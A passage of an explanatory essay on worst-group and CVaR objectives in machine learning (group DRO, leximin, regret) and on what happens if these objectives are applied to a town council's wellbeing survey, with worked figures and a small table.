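A group can also have a high loss that no model could reduce. Suppose one group's loss is 3 and can't go lower, while another's is 2.5 but could fall to 0.5. The largest loss is 3 either way, so a worst-group objective doesn't reward helping the second group. Leximin does, because it compares the second-worst groups when the worst are tied. Another solution is to judge each group against its own best attainable result, as Brodkey and colleagues do. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that worst-case value isn't always the right benchmark when reward models are uncertain.

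### Losses to others and groups too small to protect

In the hair task, tuned group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 88.9% but lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%. If 10,000 new photographs have the same mix as the training set, about 85 of them show blond men. If blond men are also the worst group both with and without group DRO, the tuned model gets about 35 more of those photographs right and about 235 more of the others wrong. Many people would accept that if mistakes did far more harm to the blond men, but not if every mistake were equally trivial. Ramesh and colleagues suggest combining the average and worst-group losses as a compromise, but leave open how much weight each should get.

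Groups smaller than the chosen fraction get weaker protection. As long as losses can't be negative, a group's total loss can't exceed that of the worst-served fraction, so

$$L_g \le \frac{\alpha}{p}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \qquad \text{when } p < \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, a group with 1% of users could have an average loss five times the figure that training minimizes. A smaller $\alpha$ protects smaller groups, but the figure then depends on fewer people and is noisier.

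No choice of fraction protects people who are missing from the training data. If a group DRO algorithm includes a group for care-home residents but has no examples from them, it cannot compute a loss for that group.

### If the loss were low wellbeing

All these methods could in principle minimize low wellbeing instead of prediction error, with each person's loss set at 10 minus their life satisfaction score. If a model correctly predicts that a woman will answer 2, its prediction error for her is zero, but her loss under the wellbeing objective is 8.

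For a statistics office, conditional value at risk is the average score of the least satisfied people. In the town, the lowest 5% are 49 of the 980 adults in households.

| What happens in the town | Mean of all 980 | Average of the lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 7.50 | 4.37 |
| Ten people fall from 7 to 2, and 97 rise from 8 to 9 | 7.55 | 3.59 |
| Ten people fall from 4 to 0 | 7.46 | 3.55 |
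| The 40 people at 4 stop answering | 7.65 | 6.00 |

The second row shows the harm that the mean hid, and the third shows a fall that would change neither the number of low scorers nor the 5th percentile. The figure can be calculated without knowing which groups the ten people belong to but, like a mean, it treats all steps on the scale as equal.

The last row shows a serious problem with using the average of the lowest 5% as a target. Losing the 40 least satisfied respondents raises that average by 1.63 but the mean by only 0.15, so an optimizer would gain far more from their absence under this target than under the mean. It may also have an incentive to manipulate the answers of those who stay.

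Training would also be much harder. An engineer can run the same photograph through a thousand versions of a model and calculate the loss each time. A council can measure a resident's satisfaction only under the policy it chose, perhaps a year later, when a new job or a bereavement may also have affected it. The council would need trials, or a reliable model of its policies' effects, to work out which policy change would reduce the loss. If it surveyed the same panel every year, it might also learn to help only the panel's members, much as a network can memorise its training photographs.

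Some losses would never reach zero. A resident in constant pain may stay at 2 whatever the council does, and a resident who scores harshly may answer 4 for a life that others would rate 7. If the council looked only at the worst-off people, both residents could draw money away from people it could help more.

Still, if a survey included the town's 20 adults outside households, the average of the lowest 5% would make a collapse in their scores much harder to miss. If all 20 fell from 4 to 1 over a winter, the mean for all 1,000 adults would still round to 7.4, but the average of the lowest 5% would drop from 4.0 to 2.8. If the survey covered only households, the average of the lowest 5% would be 4.37 both before and after.
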